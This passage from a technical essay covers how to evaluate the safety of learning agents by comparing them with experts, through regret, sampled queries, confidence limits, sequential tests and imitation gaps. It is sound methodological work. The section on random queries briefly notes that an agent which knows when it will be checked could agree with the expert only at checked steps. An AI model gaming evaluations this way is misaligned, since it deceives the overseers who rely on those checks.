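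He and colleagues explain that without restarts, an agent may get stuck in bad states within its first few steps. In that case, neither low regret, as they define it, nor a low count of bad steps is enough to ensure that the agent learns a good policy. They call this the fundamental limitation of learning in this setting.

Liu and Su were also addressing a different problem, which they illustrate with a world that has a poor region, with rewards between 0 and 1 per step, and a rich region, with rewards between 2 and 3. Crossing from one to the other takes many steps, and the agent loses a point on each. An agent with too little time to finish the crossing should stay where it is, but average-reward regret would measure it against the rich region's rewards. Their discount factor lets an evaluator choose how far ahead the agent should look, which makes the measure a better test of short-run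 performance but not a test of safety.

Starting the comparison afresh also does much less harm in the many theorems that assume there are no traps. Singh, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation*, still describe the definition used by He and colleagues as standard. They mention autonomous driving and healthcare as settings where poor decisions have real consequences, but their proofs assume that the agent can always reach every state, which is false once a car is wrecked or a patient dies.

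### Where the fault lies

An evaluator can judge an agent at its own states and still measure the harm of an irreversible mistake correctly. The performance difference identity does this by adding up the losses from the agent's departures from the expert. At the first step here, the expert could still earn 999 points after the right action and nothing after the wrong one, so the agent's departure loses 999 points. The later terms are zero, as they are when the corridor robot steps off the edge. The total equals the regret against the expert's own run.

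The identity works because it counts the whole future loss from an action at the step where the agent takes it, whereas an agreement score counts only that the agent departed from the experts' policies. Liu and Su's measure never counts what the agent lost by entering Hell, because by the next step the ideal policy has to start from Hell too.

The measure that He and colleagues use is somewhere in between. *Q-learning with Logarithmic Regret* (2020) rewrites each term of this kind of regret as an expected, discounted sum of gaps, where each gap is the long-term value the agent loses through one action. Going to Hell therefore does count as a long-term loss. It comes to only 99 points because a discount factor of 0.99 gives almost no weight to rewards several hundred steps away. With a factor of 0.999 the loss would be 999 points, which happens to match the 1,000-step run exactly. (If the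 mistake comes later in a run, it also appears, discounted, in the terms for the steps before it, so the sum isn't an exact account of the loss.)

An evaluator can still compare the agent with the expert on the agent's own trajectory if the comparison includes long-term consequences and covers the run from its first step.

### Ways to count what a trap costs

Weighting each departure by the points it loses in the long run uses comparisons the evaluator already has and shows which step did the damage. But it requires a good estimate of what would happen through the end of the run if the expert took over after each action. Recordings of an expert who always went to Heaven contain no data about Hell, so the estimate has to come from a simulator, a model of the world or records of other agents' accidents. An estimate that looks only 100 steps ahead would put the loss from going to Hell at about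 100 points instead of 999.

The evaluator can instead run the expert separately from the same start and compare the expert's total reward or harm with the agent's. The evaluator then doesn't have to estimate the harm or lost reward from each action, or ask the expert what to do in the agent's states. Existing recordings of the expert can be used if they began under the same conditions. The evaluator does need a way to measure reward or harm in both runs, and enough runs to average out luck. This is easy in a simulator, but in a hospital the doctor and the agent can't both treat the same patient from the same starting condition, so the evaluator would need comparable groups of patients.

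Moulin and Neu (2023), in *Optimistic Planning by Regularized Dynamic Programming*, judge each of the learner's policies by how well it would do from the initial states rather than along the learner's trajectory. A policy that leads to Hell then keeps a bad score for as long as the agent uses it. But their method needs a reset action that returns the agent to a starting state, which a robot at the bottom of a real drop doesn't have. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent would use this action about once every 100 steps.

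Separate runs also let an evaluator compare where the agent and the expert spend their time, even if nobody can measure the reward. In Heaven or Hell, the total variation distance between the fractions of time they spend in each state is 0.999, so this comparison clearly reveals a departure that barely lowers the agreement score. However, it can't show which of the two ended up in the better place. If states never repeat exactly, the evaluator also has to decide which ones count as the same.

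Both of these remedies measure damage, and a separate run does so only after the damage has happened. To prevent damage, the agent can check whether an action is reversible before taking it. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* lists a version of this among the known approaches to safe exploration, in which the agent takes only actions that will probably allow it to return to its current state. The agent then has to predict where an untried action leads and whether it could get back, which is very hard if it knows nothing about the world.

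The rule can also be far too strict. If the agent in Heaven or Hell could wait at the start, the rule would keep it there, because both actions are irreversible, and it would earn nothing, just like the agent in Hell. The corridor robot can't walk backwards, so the rule would forbid even the forward action. A designer has to decide what the agent must be able to recover, such as its ability to keep walking, and ignore changes that don't matter.

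It seems more useful to treat irreversibility as a reason to query the expert than as a reason to refuse. In Heaven or Hell, one query at the first step would save all 999 points. The agent would still have to recognise, before taking that step, that it might be irreversible.

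## How much can be inferred from a limited number of steps

An evaluator who can't ask the expert about every one of the agent's steps can ask about a small sample and estimate the disagreement rate from the answers. The accuracy of that estimate depends on the size of the sample and on how the evaluator chose the steps.

### Asking at random

Suppose the evaluator queries the expert at each step with the same probability $p$, whatever the agent is doing. Let $q_t$ be 1 if there is a query at step $t$ and 0 if there isn't, and let $d_t$ be 1 if the agent's action differs from the expert's. The estimated disagreement rate over $T$ steps is

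$$\hat\varepsilon = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{q_t}{p}\, d_t.$$

Each disagreement found counts $1/p$ times, to account for disagreements at steps nobody checked. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm includes random queries of this kind, and they prove that such a weighted count is *unbiased*, meaning correct on average. The timing of a query is independent of both actions, so the average of $q_t d_t/p$ equals the average of $q_t/p$, which is 1, times the average of $d_t$.

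This independence is easy to lose. The agent must choose its action before it knows whether the evaluator will query the expert at that step. Otherwise, it could copy the expert's answer and agree perfectly at exactly the steps the evaluator checks. Querying at regular intervals is also risky. If a walking robot's gait repeats every 20 steps, an evaluator who queries every 20th step always sees the robot at the same point in its gait.

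Asking the expert about 5% of 2,000 steps gives about 100 answers. If the expert disagrees with the agent on three of them, the estimated disagreement rate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.6% to 8.5%. The agent may have departed from the expert on as few as 12 of the 2,000 steps or as many as 170.

That interval comes from the Clopper-Pearson method, which uses exact binomial probabilities. The textbook shortcut of 1.96 standard errors either side gives −0.3% to 6.3%, but a rate cannot be negative. With no disagreements, the shortcut gives an interval of zero width, while the exact upper limit is 3.6%. *Physical AI* recommends the exact method, or the similar Wilson interval, for rates near 0 or 1.

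### Asking where the agent looks unsafe

Many agents query the expert mainly in unfamiliar or suspicious states. This is a sensible way to prevent harm, but it makes the disagreement rate on those queries a poor estimate of the overall rate. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 steps look suspicious, and the agent disagrees with the expert on 20% of those and 1% of the rest. An evaluator who queries the expert only at the suspicious steps would find a rate of 20%, while the overall rate is 2.9%, or 58 steps.

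If the evaluator knows the probability $p_t$ of a query at each step, dividing each disagreement by its own $p_t$ removes the bias, provided $p_t$ is never zero. Here are four ways of asking, with the results each would give on average:

| Chance of a query: suspicious steps / other steps | Answers | Disagreements among answers | Weighted estimate | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
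| 40% / never | 80 | 20% | 2.0% | 0.4 |
| 40% / 2% | 116 | 14% | 2.9% | 1.5 |
| 20% / 4.5% | 121 | 7% | 2.9% | 1.2 |
| 5.8% / 5.8% | 116 | 2.9% | 2.9% | 1.5 |

The first method has the smallest standard error, but its estimate is wrong because weighting can't correct for steps that had no chance of being queried. Surprisingly, the second method is no more precise than choosing queries at random from all steps, because it checks so few ordinary steps that each disagreement among them counts 50 times.

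Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, study the similar problem of choosing situations in which to test an agent. They prove that favouring situations in proportion to the square root of their chance of failure gives the most precise estimate of the agent's failure rate. By the same rule, steps with 20 times the disagreement rate should be about 4.5 times as likely to get a query, as in the third row.

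### Harm that hasn't happened yet

If $n$ independent checks find no harmful departure, the 95% upper limit on the rate is the $\varepsilon$ that solves $(1-\varepsilon)^n = 0.05$, which is about $3/n$. With 3,000 clean checks, the limit is 0.1% per step. If every harmful departure causes an accident, a robot at that limit would have a 9.5% chance of an accident in a 100-step run, the same as the corridor robot that drifts all the way. Showing that a robot steps off the edge no more often than the careful expert, who does so once in a million steps, would take about three million clean checks.

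An evaluator who can read both policies' probabilities may need far fewer checks, but still has to sample the right states.

Small samples of whole runs support even weaker inferences. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) lists Wilson intervals for ten trials, and the interval for ten successes out of ten still allows a 28% failure rate.

GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, build an acceptance test on exact limits of this kind. The test treats the agent as a black box and passes it only if the upper limit on its failure rate is at most 5%. At 90% confidence, 45 episodes in a row without a failure would be enough to pass a single test. They ran 10,000 episodes in each setting, and a policy with no safety violations got an upper limit of 0.04%. They rejected another policy, which failed 4.6% of its episodes, because its upper limit was 5.1%.

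A limit like this applies only under the conditions of the test. In a navigation task, one policy passed with a failure rate of 2.9%, but it failed 68% of the time when GS and colleagues added noise to both its observations and actions.

### Why neighbouring steps count for less

The $3/n$ rule assumes that the checks are independent, but an agent near the edge of a drop at one step is usually still there at the next. The robot in the earlier example drifts for the whole of one run in 50, so its disagreement rate is 2%. If an evaluator checks every step of 30 runs, 3,000 steps in all, there is a 55% chance that the robot drifts in none of those runs. The evaluator would then see 3,000 agreements and conclude from the rule that the rate is below 0.1%.

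If the evaluator had spread the same number of queries at random over 600 runs, about five to a run, the chance of missing every bad run would be about six in a million. A common approximation for the number of independent answers that $n$ correlated ones are worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho},$$

where $m$ is the number of answers per run and $\rho$ is the correlation between two answers from the same run. For this robot $\rho$ is 1, so the 3,000 answers from 30 runs are worth 30. Even if $\rho$ were only 0.1, they would be worth about 275.

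Random timing keeps the estimate unbiased even when the steps are closely related, but the interval from 0.6% to 8.5% is valid only for the 2,000 steps it came from, not for the agent's next 2,000. If the first 2,000 came from 20 runs and all three disagreements fell in the same one, the evaluator has found disagreement in one run out of 20, which is consistent with disagreement occurring in anywhere from 0.1% to 25% of runs.

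It is safest to count runs rather than steps. Thirty clean runs of 100 steps give an upper limit of 9.5% on the chance of harm per run. Treating them as 3,000 independent steps gives the same figure, but counting runs requires no assumption about how the steps are related. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark in which robots do one job after another without a reset, recommends treating the run as the unit because each job depends on the state left by earlier ones. It also warns that statistical corrections for such clustering can be unreliable when there are few runs.

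Separate runs can also be related. *Physical AI* points out that robot trials may share a setup or an operator. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), the sample size for claims about objects a robot has never handled is the number of objects tested, however many times the robot tries each one. GS and colleagues avoid most of this problem by resetting their simulator to a new random state before every episode. An agent that is never reset has only one run, so its thousands of steps are a single observation of whether it falls into a trap.

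### Looking for failures

Uesato and colleagues studied a simulated humanoid that had trained for fewer than 300,000 episodes and fell about once every 110,000 episodes. An evaluator testing at random would need about 330,000 episodes, more than the agent's entire training, to have a 95% chance of seeing a fall. With fewer episodes, the evaluator would probably conclude that the agent never falls.

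Their alternative is to predict which starting conditions are dangerous and test those. The final agent fails too rarely to provide enough training data for such a predictor, so they used records from earlier in training, when the agent failed more often. They trained a neural network on these records to predict the chance of failure from the starting condition and the stage of training. The search draws a batch of possible starting conditions, runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the agent fails.

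For the median agent, the search took 33 episodes to find a failure of the humanoid, compared with 110,000 for random testing. In a driving simulator, it took 5 episodes instead of about 1,000. Including the time to train the predictor, the humanoid search was 61 times as fast as random testing.

Finding a failure doesn't show how often failures happen. To estimate that, Uesato and colleagues test risky starting conditions more often and give each resulting failure a smaller weight. An evaluator would do the same with queries in suspicious states. If $f(x)$ is the predicted risk of starting condition $x$, the method keeps $x$ for testing with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$ and weights any failure by $1/\sqrt{f(x)}$. The estimate is unbiased even if the predictions are poor, as long as none is zero. Getting within a factor of three of the humanoid's true failure rate, with 95% confidence, took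 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000.

They also compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent saved during training. After 500,000 episodes of random testing, 36 of the 50 had never failed, so random testing could not separate those 36. With the weighted method, they picked a version more than three times as reliable as the one they would have chosen by random testing.

All this relies on the final agent failing in ways related to how the weaker agents failed. If training removes the old failures and introduces a new kind, the predictor will steer the search away from the new failures. The estimate is still right on average, but most evaluators would get a figure too low and a few would get one far too high. An expert comparison might help because it gives a graded signal at every step, whereas the search learns from failures alone.

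Recent work applies the idea to vision-language-action models, which control robots from camera images and written instructions. In *FATE-VLA*, Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026) argue that these models' failures are sparse and clustered, so randomly chosen test scenes can miss them. Their search uses earlier results to choose new scenes while also seeking variety, and it found up to 29.7% more failures than the methods they compared it with. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) leaves out scenes in which the robot fails every time, to concentrate on tasks near the limit of its abilities. An evaluator can estimate a failure rate from such a search only if they know how likely it was to pick each scene and weight the results accordingly.

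### Stopping early

Evaluators usually watch results come in and are tempted to stop once the results look convincing. *AV-AIVAT* (2026) simulated 2,000 comparisons between game-playing agents that had no real difference, and checked an ordinary confidence interval after every hand. In 61% of the comparisons, the interval falsely showed a difference at some point, typically after about 59 hands.

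*Sequential tests* allow for repeated looks. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, compare a new robot policy with an old one using scores $r$ between 0 and 1. Their measure of evidence starts at $X_0 = 1$, and after each pair of trials it becomes

$$X_{n+1} = \left(1 + \xi\,(r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}})\right)X_n,$$

where the test sets $\xi$, between 0 and 1, before seeing the scores. If the new policy is no better, $X$ doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it *ever* reaches 20 is at most one in 20. The evaluator can therefore look after every trial and stop at 20 with 95% confidence. To compare an agent with an expert in separate runs, the score could be one minus the harm in each run.

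On a set of 2,000 simulated trials, sequential tests using pass-or-fail scores needed 25% to 35% fewer trials than the fixed plan. With scores that gave partial credit for progress, they needed about 70% fewer. This suggests that a graded measure of danger would also distinguish two policies sooner than a count of accidents would.

It still takes many trials to tell apart two policies with similar success rates. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) report in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* that robotics researchers typically run 10 to 60 trials per policy. Their own sequential test distinguished success rates of 56% and 92% after about 20 trials each. It couldn't distinguish 59% from 68% after 100 trials each, and they estimate that this would take about 500. Running the two policies from matched starting conditions helps, and *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* gives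 57 matched pairs as the number needed to detect a 20-point difference.

*AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) ranks many policies at once while limiting the chance of any mistake in the ranking. It needed up to 50% fewer trials on real robots than earlier rigorous methods. Even so, 5,106 trials of seven policies left the best five tied.

When harm is rare, these methods can identify a dangerous agent quickly, but they don't reduce the number of runs needed to show that an agent is safe. Putting an upper limit of 0.1% on the rate of harm still takes about 3,000 runs without harm. The methods also assume independent trials of policies that don't change, but an agent's policy keeps changing during training.

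### When the policy keeps changing

If the agent updated its policy 20 times during the 2,000 steps, the 100 answers include only about five for each version. The 3% is still a fair estimate of how often the agent disagreed over the whole period, but the latest version may be much better or worse.

The expert's old answers remain useful if the expert hasn't changed. The evaluator can run the current policy on the stored states and compare its actions with the stored answers, without querying the expert again. The actions are then current, but the states are still the ones that earlier versions of the policy reached. An agent trained on the stored answers will also agree with them more often than with new ones, so it makes sense to keep some answers out of training.

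Correcting for the states as well requires reweighting whole runs. The standard method, *importance sampling*, estimates the expected harm of a new policy $\pi$ from $n$ runs of an old one. Niekum, in *Scaling Probabilistically Safe Learning to Robotics*, gives the formula for rewards. With $H_i$ as the harm in run $i$, it becomes

$$\hat J(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t^i \mid s_t^i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t^i \mid s_t^i)}\right]H_i.$$

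The product is how many times as likely the run would have been under the new policy as under the old one. The environment's probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel. The estimate is unbiased if the old policy had some chance of taking each action the new one might take.

This method is attractive for safety because it evaluates the new policy without running it. But each old run's weight is a product over all its steps, so weights can vary widely between runs. Suppose the old policy drifts on 10% of steps and the new one on 20%. A typical old run of 100 steps has ten drifts and gets a weight of 0.03. A run with 20 drifts gets a weight of 85, but only about one old run in 500 has at least that many. Nearly all of the estimate therefore depends on a few unusual runs.

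If the chi-squared divergence between the policies is $\chi^2$ at every state, the average squared weight after $T$ steps is $(1+\chi^2)^T$. Here $\chi^2$ is 0.11, so it is 2.9 after ten steps and about 38,000 after 100. The average squared weight is roughly the number of old runs needed to match the information in one run of the new policy.

*High-confidence off-policy evaluation* uses the old runs to calculate a limit on the new policy's expected reward or harm that holds with a chosen probability. A designer could then reject an update before the agent ever acts on it. The simplest version adds a margin of

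$$b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

to the estimated harm, where $b$ is the largest value that a single weighted run could contribute and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of error. In the example a run of 100 drifts has a weight of $2^{100}$, so the margin is useless. This inequality can be very loose even without weights. GS and colleagues used it on 10,000 episodes with an average reward of 21.7, and the guaranteed minimum was −278, because the calculation allowed for rewards anywhere in a range of about 20,000 points.

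Niekum notes that much tighter inequalities exist under certain conditions, and describes two other improvements. A *doubly robust* estimator starts from a learned model's predictions and uses the weighted data to correct them. It is unbiased even if the model is wrong, and usually varies less. The *bootstrap* resamples the old runs many times at random and measures how much the estimate changes between resamples. Niekum calls such methods "semi-safe" because their limits are approximate. The ordinary bootstrap does not help with rare accidents such as falls, because if none of the old runs includes a fall, none of the resamples will either.

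Asking the expert again after a large update is often simpler. *AgentAssay* (2026), which tests AI agents for loss of performance, gives sample sizes for detecting a fall in the pass rate from 90% to 80%. A test with a fixed sample size needs about 109 trials, while a sequential test needs on average about 52 if the rate has not changed and 34 if it has fallen. The same calculation applies to agreement with an expert, but the changes that matter for safety can be much smaller. With the same error rates, a fixed-size test needs about 12,000 independent answers to detect a rise in disagreement from 0.1% to 0.2%.

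## When the expert is a poor standard of safety

An expert's answers show only how far the agent's policy is from the expert's, no matter how many an evaluator collects. That distance is evidence about safety only if the expert's action would be safe for this agent in this state. Even an expert with an excellent record may choose an action that would be unsafe for the agent.

### Experts outside their usual states

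Suppose an expert slips onto an icy lip once in 1,000 runs and, once there, falls one time in ten. Alone, the expert falls once in 10,000 runs. If an agent wanders onto the lip in half of its runs and the expert then takes over, the pair falls once in 20 runs. The expert recovers as reliably as before, but has to do so 500 times as often.

Ebtekar and Cohen raise this problem about their own guarantee, because each expert inherits the past actions of the agent and the other experts. For example, two experts might take turns controlling a robot on a loading platform. One sometimes opens the safety gate to move cargo and always shuts it afterwards. The other never opens the gate and lets the robot brush along it. Either expert would be safe alone. But when the agent hands control to a random expert to learn, that expert's turn ends after a preset number of steps (about 230 at step one million,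 if $\gamma = 0.99$), so the first expert's turn may end while the gate is open. The second may then steer the robot off the platform.

Cohen and Hutter point out that an expert may not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if the sequence is too complicated for the expert to carry out by accident. Their remark concerns experts who watch and intervene, but it seems to apply also to experts who take over. If the agent has completed nine steps of a ten-step sequence, the expert may finish it with an action that looks ordinary.

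Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) showed in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a program's competence can be very narrow. They trained agents on Amidar, a video game in which the player fills in line segments on a grid while avoiding five enemies. One agent's score fell by an order of magnitude when the researchers filled in a single segment before the start, even though this brought the player closer to finishing the level. The agents also consistently overestimated how well they would do from unfamiliar states, including states that people or other agents had reached. An expert's own forecast is therefore a poor guide to whether it can cope in an unfamiliar state.

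Language models provide a more recent example. In *on-policy distillation*, a small model writes an answer and learns from the probabilities that a larger model gives to each next piece of text, which amounts to an own-state comparison. *O²PD* (2026) tested a larger model that solved 85.8% of a set of mathematics problems alone, while the smaller one solved 73.8%. The larger model's accuracy fell when it had to continue from the smaller one's partial answers, and longer partial answers lowered it further. The problem depends on the task. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026) reports that the larger models stayed reliable on search and on questions that require several steps of lookup, but not in mathematics, where starting from the larger model's own partial work raised the smaller model's score on a competition test from 28.3 to 36.7.

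Human experts may also describe a different action from the one they would perform. In *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) had ten students teach a robot arm to push one object clear of a cluster. Robots succeeded about 60% of the time when they learned only from students driving the arm, and 40% of the time when two-thirds of the lessons came from students watching a video of the robot and marking what it should have done. Five of the students then drove the arm and tried to enter the same movements through the marking interface. The correlation between the driven and marked movements was 0.60 for rotation and 0.22 for extending the arm. An evaluator who judged an agent against such markings would blame it for much of the experts' inconsistency.

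The best remedy is to let the expert practise in the agent's states. *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) trains the larger model to reach correct answers from the smaller model's partial ones before the larger model starts teaching. In Amidar, agents that began each training game with 50 random moves scored almost twice as much as agents that didn't when both started from states that people had reached. If the expert can't practise, an evaluator can ignore its answers after the point where they become unreliable. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) does this in training. If the smaller model's answer is wrong, the method uses the teacher's guidance only on the first part of that answer.

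### Experts who know more than the agent

Suppose a parked lorry hides a side road, and one time in 1,000 a car is about to pull out. The expert is a program that reads every car's position from the simulator, so it brakes only when a car is there. An agent with a camera can't see behind the lorry. If it never slows down, it agrees with the expert 99.9% of the time and crashes once in 1,000 passes. Always slowing down would prevent the crashes, but the agent would then almost always disagree with the expert.

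Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call the resulting difference between the expert's policy and the best imitation of it the *imitation gap*. They prove that an imitator who sees only an observation $o$ learns the expert's average behaviour over all the states that look like $o$:

$$\pi(o) = \mathbb{E}\left[e(S) \mid f(S) = o\right],$$

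where $f(S)$ is what the agent sees in state $S$. The average can be a bad policy even if the expert is perfect. In their example, the first of several doors needs a code and always pays 1 point. One of the others, chosen at random each time, pays 2 points, and the rest cost 2. The expert knows which door is the good one and opens it. With four doors, the results are:

| Policy | Agreement with the expert | Average points |
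|---|---|---|
| Expert | 100% | 2 |
| Agent that enters the code | 0% | 1 |
| Agent that picks one of the other three at random | 33% | −0.67 |

The agreement score ranks the gambler above the careful agent. Weighting each departure from the expert's policy by the points it loses corrects the order, because the careful agent loses 1 point compared with the expert and the gambler loses 2.67. But this still penalizes the careful agent for not knowing something it could not have found out.

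Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*, measured the effect in a driving simulator. The simulator's usual expert reacts to vehicles that the agent's sensors can't detect and knows other cars' exact speeds, so it can pass them with very little margin. Nguyen and colleagues call some of its demonstrations "successful but dangerous." They rebuilt the expert to ignore road users outside the agent's camera view, slow down at night and in heavy rain, and leave more room for oncoming traffic when turning. The same agent, trained on the same amount of data from the new expert, scored 34.1 out of 100 on routes of about two kilometres, up from 22.5. The score combines the distance completed with penalties for collisions and other infractions. The two experts scored the same on these routes, so their scores didn't show that the agent would learn much better from one than the other.

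The agent may also need to take actions the expert never has to, such as edging forward to look past the lorry. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) deals with this by giving the agent prior beliefs about the downsides of exploring, which it weighs against following the demonstrations. Sometimes exploring can't reveal what the expert knows. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* describes a scheduling expert that sees which patients will arrive later and tends never to turn away those in the top priority class. An agent without that foresight can't reproduce the expert's decisions, however well it learns.

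An evaluator should therefore compare the agent with an expert that sees only what the agent sees. If the expert has to keep its extra knowledge, the evaluator can look for the states where that knowledge makes no difference. *RAIL* (2026) shows that there is no gap if the expert's extra observations don't help to predict its action once we know what the agent observes. Weihs and colleagues estimate where a similar condition holds by training a second model to predict the expert's action from the agent's observations. Their agent imitates the expert where the prediction is good and learns from rewards elsewhere. An evaluator could use the same model to decide which disagreements to count, but would then need another safety test for the danger behind the lorry.

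### Agreement for the wrong reason

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a driving agent whose camera view includes the dashboard. A light there comes on whenever the driver brakes. The agent learns to brake when the light is on, which matches the expert's recordings very well. When it drives alone, the light stays off because the agent hasn't braked, so it doesn't brake for a pedestrian. An identical agent that can't see the dashboard drives well.

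*Causal confusion* of this kind can be very hard to see in recordings. If the expert brakes for ten consecutive steps in every 1,000, a rule that repeats the expert's previous action is wrong only when braking starts and stops, so it agrees with the expert 99.8% of the time. But an agent that follows this rule when acting repeats its own previous action, so it never starts to brake.

In de Haan and colleagues' experiments, agents performed worse on several control tasks and Atari games when they could also see the previous action. In Pong, the agent that saw it predicted the expert's held-out actions better but scored lower when it played. They also cite an earlier driving experiment in which agents that saw the car's recent path predicted the expert better than agents that didn't, but had about twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4, with a large spread in both figures).

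An own-state comparison reveals the brake-light agent's mistake at the first pedestrian, while a comparison on the expert's recordings doesn't. But even an own-state comparison can't detect a false cue that stays reliable throughout training. In *CIVIL* (2025), a robot learns to make coffee with a cup that always stands next to a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl, and then grasp the cup every time, on its own runs as well as the expert's, until somebody moves the bowl.

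The most direct test is to change something that shouldn't matter and see whether the agent's action changes when the expert's doesn't. De Haan and colleagues automate a version of this. They train one network to act with any subset of its $n$ inputs hidden, so each of the $2^n$ subsets represents a possible explanation of the expert's behaviour. They then query the expert in the states where the resulting policies' actions differ most, and keep the explanation that best predicts the expert's answers. This took far fewer queries than DAgger. If no expert is available, their method runs the candidate policies and compares their rewards. That is fine in Pong, but on a road it would require testing the brake-light agent in traffic.

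Later methods avoid querying the expert by using other information. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) assumes that the misleading cue is the previous action, a case common enough to justify its own method. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) varies the starting conditions of the demonstrations to find misleading inputs, then hides them from the agent. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people looked while demonstrating the task. These methods make the agent less likely to rely on misleading cues, but an evaluator still has to think of testing it with the bowl moved.

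### Agents that are better than their experts

If an evaluator can estimate well what each action leads to, the evaluator can permit harmless improvements, such as jogging in the corridor. Otherwise, the evaluator has only the experts' behaviour to go on when judging which improvements are safe.

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen et al., 2024) shows exactly how much improvement safe demonstrations can justify. It assumes that the experts may have different goals but all obey the same unknown limits on harm, and that harm is a weighted sum of known features of behaviour. Each expert's policy then corresponds to a point whose coordinates are the policy's expected totals of those features. Any weighted average of these points is also within the limits, so the agent can safely pursue a new goal with any policy whose point is such an average.

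Suppose one driver spends four seconds per trip close to the car in front and none near the edge of the lane, while another does the reverse. A policy that spends two seconds on each is safe. But a driver who does neither is outside the set, so the method can't certify the most careful driver. Lindner and colleagues prove that no method could safely allow more without further assumptions. For any policy outside the set, there are possible limits that the policy would break but under which each expert's behaviour would still be the best way to reach some goal. Rejecting the careful driver seems absurd only because we already know that tailgating is dangerous, which the demonstrations alone don't establish. If the evaluator assumes that less tailgating is never worse, the careful driver passes.

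The features also have to capture the harm. If the only feature in the tree example is the car's average position, a car that drives straight into the tree falls halfway between the two experts' cars and counts as safe.

Adding more varied experts enlarges the set of permitted behaviour, as it does under Ebtekar and Cohen's rule, which forbids only what every expert would avoid. But each new expert may have a bad habit, which would then be permitted too. If each expert independently has a 1% chance of having a bad habit, a group of ten has a 9.6% chance of including at least one expert who does.

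Unnecessary interventions also cost more as the agent improves. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Body and Soul*, give a simple formula for this. Let $b$ be the agent's success rate alone, $r$ the share of those successes that survive supervision, and $s$ the share of its failures that supervision rescues. The supervised agent succeeds at a rate of $br + (1-b)s$, so supervision does no net damage if

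$$r \geq 1 - \frac{1-b}{b}\,s.$$

In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra supervised a robot policy on 200 simulated household scenes. The supervised policy succeeded in 104 of the 115 scenes where the policy had succeeded alone and in 37 of the 85 where it had failed, which raised the success rate from 57.5% to 70.5%. At the same rates, a policy that succeeds 95% of the time alone would drop to 88%. The same arithmetic applies if success means finishing without harm. A switch that helps early in training can therefore make a good agent worse later, and a designer who never loosens it keeps the guarantee but gets more accidents as well as worse performance.

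### What to check beforehand

A safety comparison should start with the expert's own failure rate, measured on runs as long as the agent's. In Nguyen and colleagues' comparison, the original driving expert scored 97 on routes of 150 metres, 73 on routes of two kilometres and 36 on routes of about 12 kilometres in another town. Much of the drop is due to the scoring, which multiplies the penalties together, but the first score alone would make the expert look nearly faultless.

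How well the expert does from the states the agent reaches matters more, and it is easy to measure in a simulator. Witty and colleagues stop one agent partway through a run and let another continue from there. An evaluator can likewise have the expert take over from the agent at different points in a run, then check whether the expert does better from each point than the agent would have by continuing. It makes sense to report the runs that were going badly separately. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* found that when the student's answer was wrong, the teacher's accuracy fell markedly as the partial answer got longer, and runs that are going wrong are the ones in which an expert is most needed.

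Detecting trouble in time doesn't show that anyone can fix it. *RESETTLE* (2026), which triggers corrections when a robot's proposed actions disagree, warns that a trigger doesn't show that a brief intervention can still prevent failure. In a separate check by Shen and colleagues, 22 of 35 failed attempts at a skill still missed their goal after the supervisor stepped in. When the experts are human, the evaluator should test the people who will do the job. *Highly automated driving*, a study of drivers taking over from an automated car, found that working memory was the main factor in whether they avoided a collision, followed by hand-eye coordination and driving experience.

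The evaluator can also ask several experts about the same states with little extra effort. If the experts disagree, the answer depends on the choice of expert, and the evaluator can look into those states before relying on any one expert. Agreement is weaker evidence, because experts who can all see behind the lorry will all drive past it at full speed. It may be more informative to ask the same expert twice, once with everything they normally know and once with only the agent's view. Copying the expert could be reckless in states where the two answers differ.

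## Whether closeness to an expert predicts safe outcomes

Even if an expert is competent and sees only what the agent sees, comparing the agent with the expert is useful for safety only if agents that stay closer to the expert also do less harm. Researchers can test this by scoring many agents on both closeness and harm and checking whether the scores correlate. The clearest tests come from self-driving car research, where recordings of human drivers are plentiful and simulators can count crashes.

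In an *open-loop* test, the agent sees images from an expert's recorded drive and plans what to do next, and the evaluator compares this plan with what the expert did. The agent never carries out its plan, so this is an expert-state comparison. In a *closed-loop* test, the agent drives in a simulator and must deal with the results of its own mistakes. Open-loop tests are much easier to run, but in theory an agent with a small error on the expert's states can still have a high risk. The correlation $r$ between open-loop and closed-loop scores measures how serious this problem is in practice. It is 1 or −1 if one score predicts the other perfectly and near 0 if one doesn't help predict the other.

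### Steering errors

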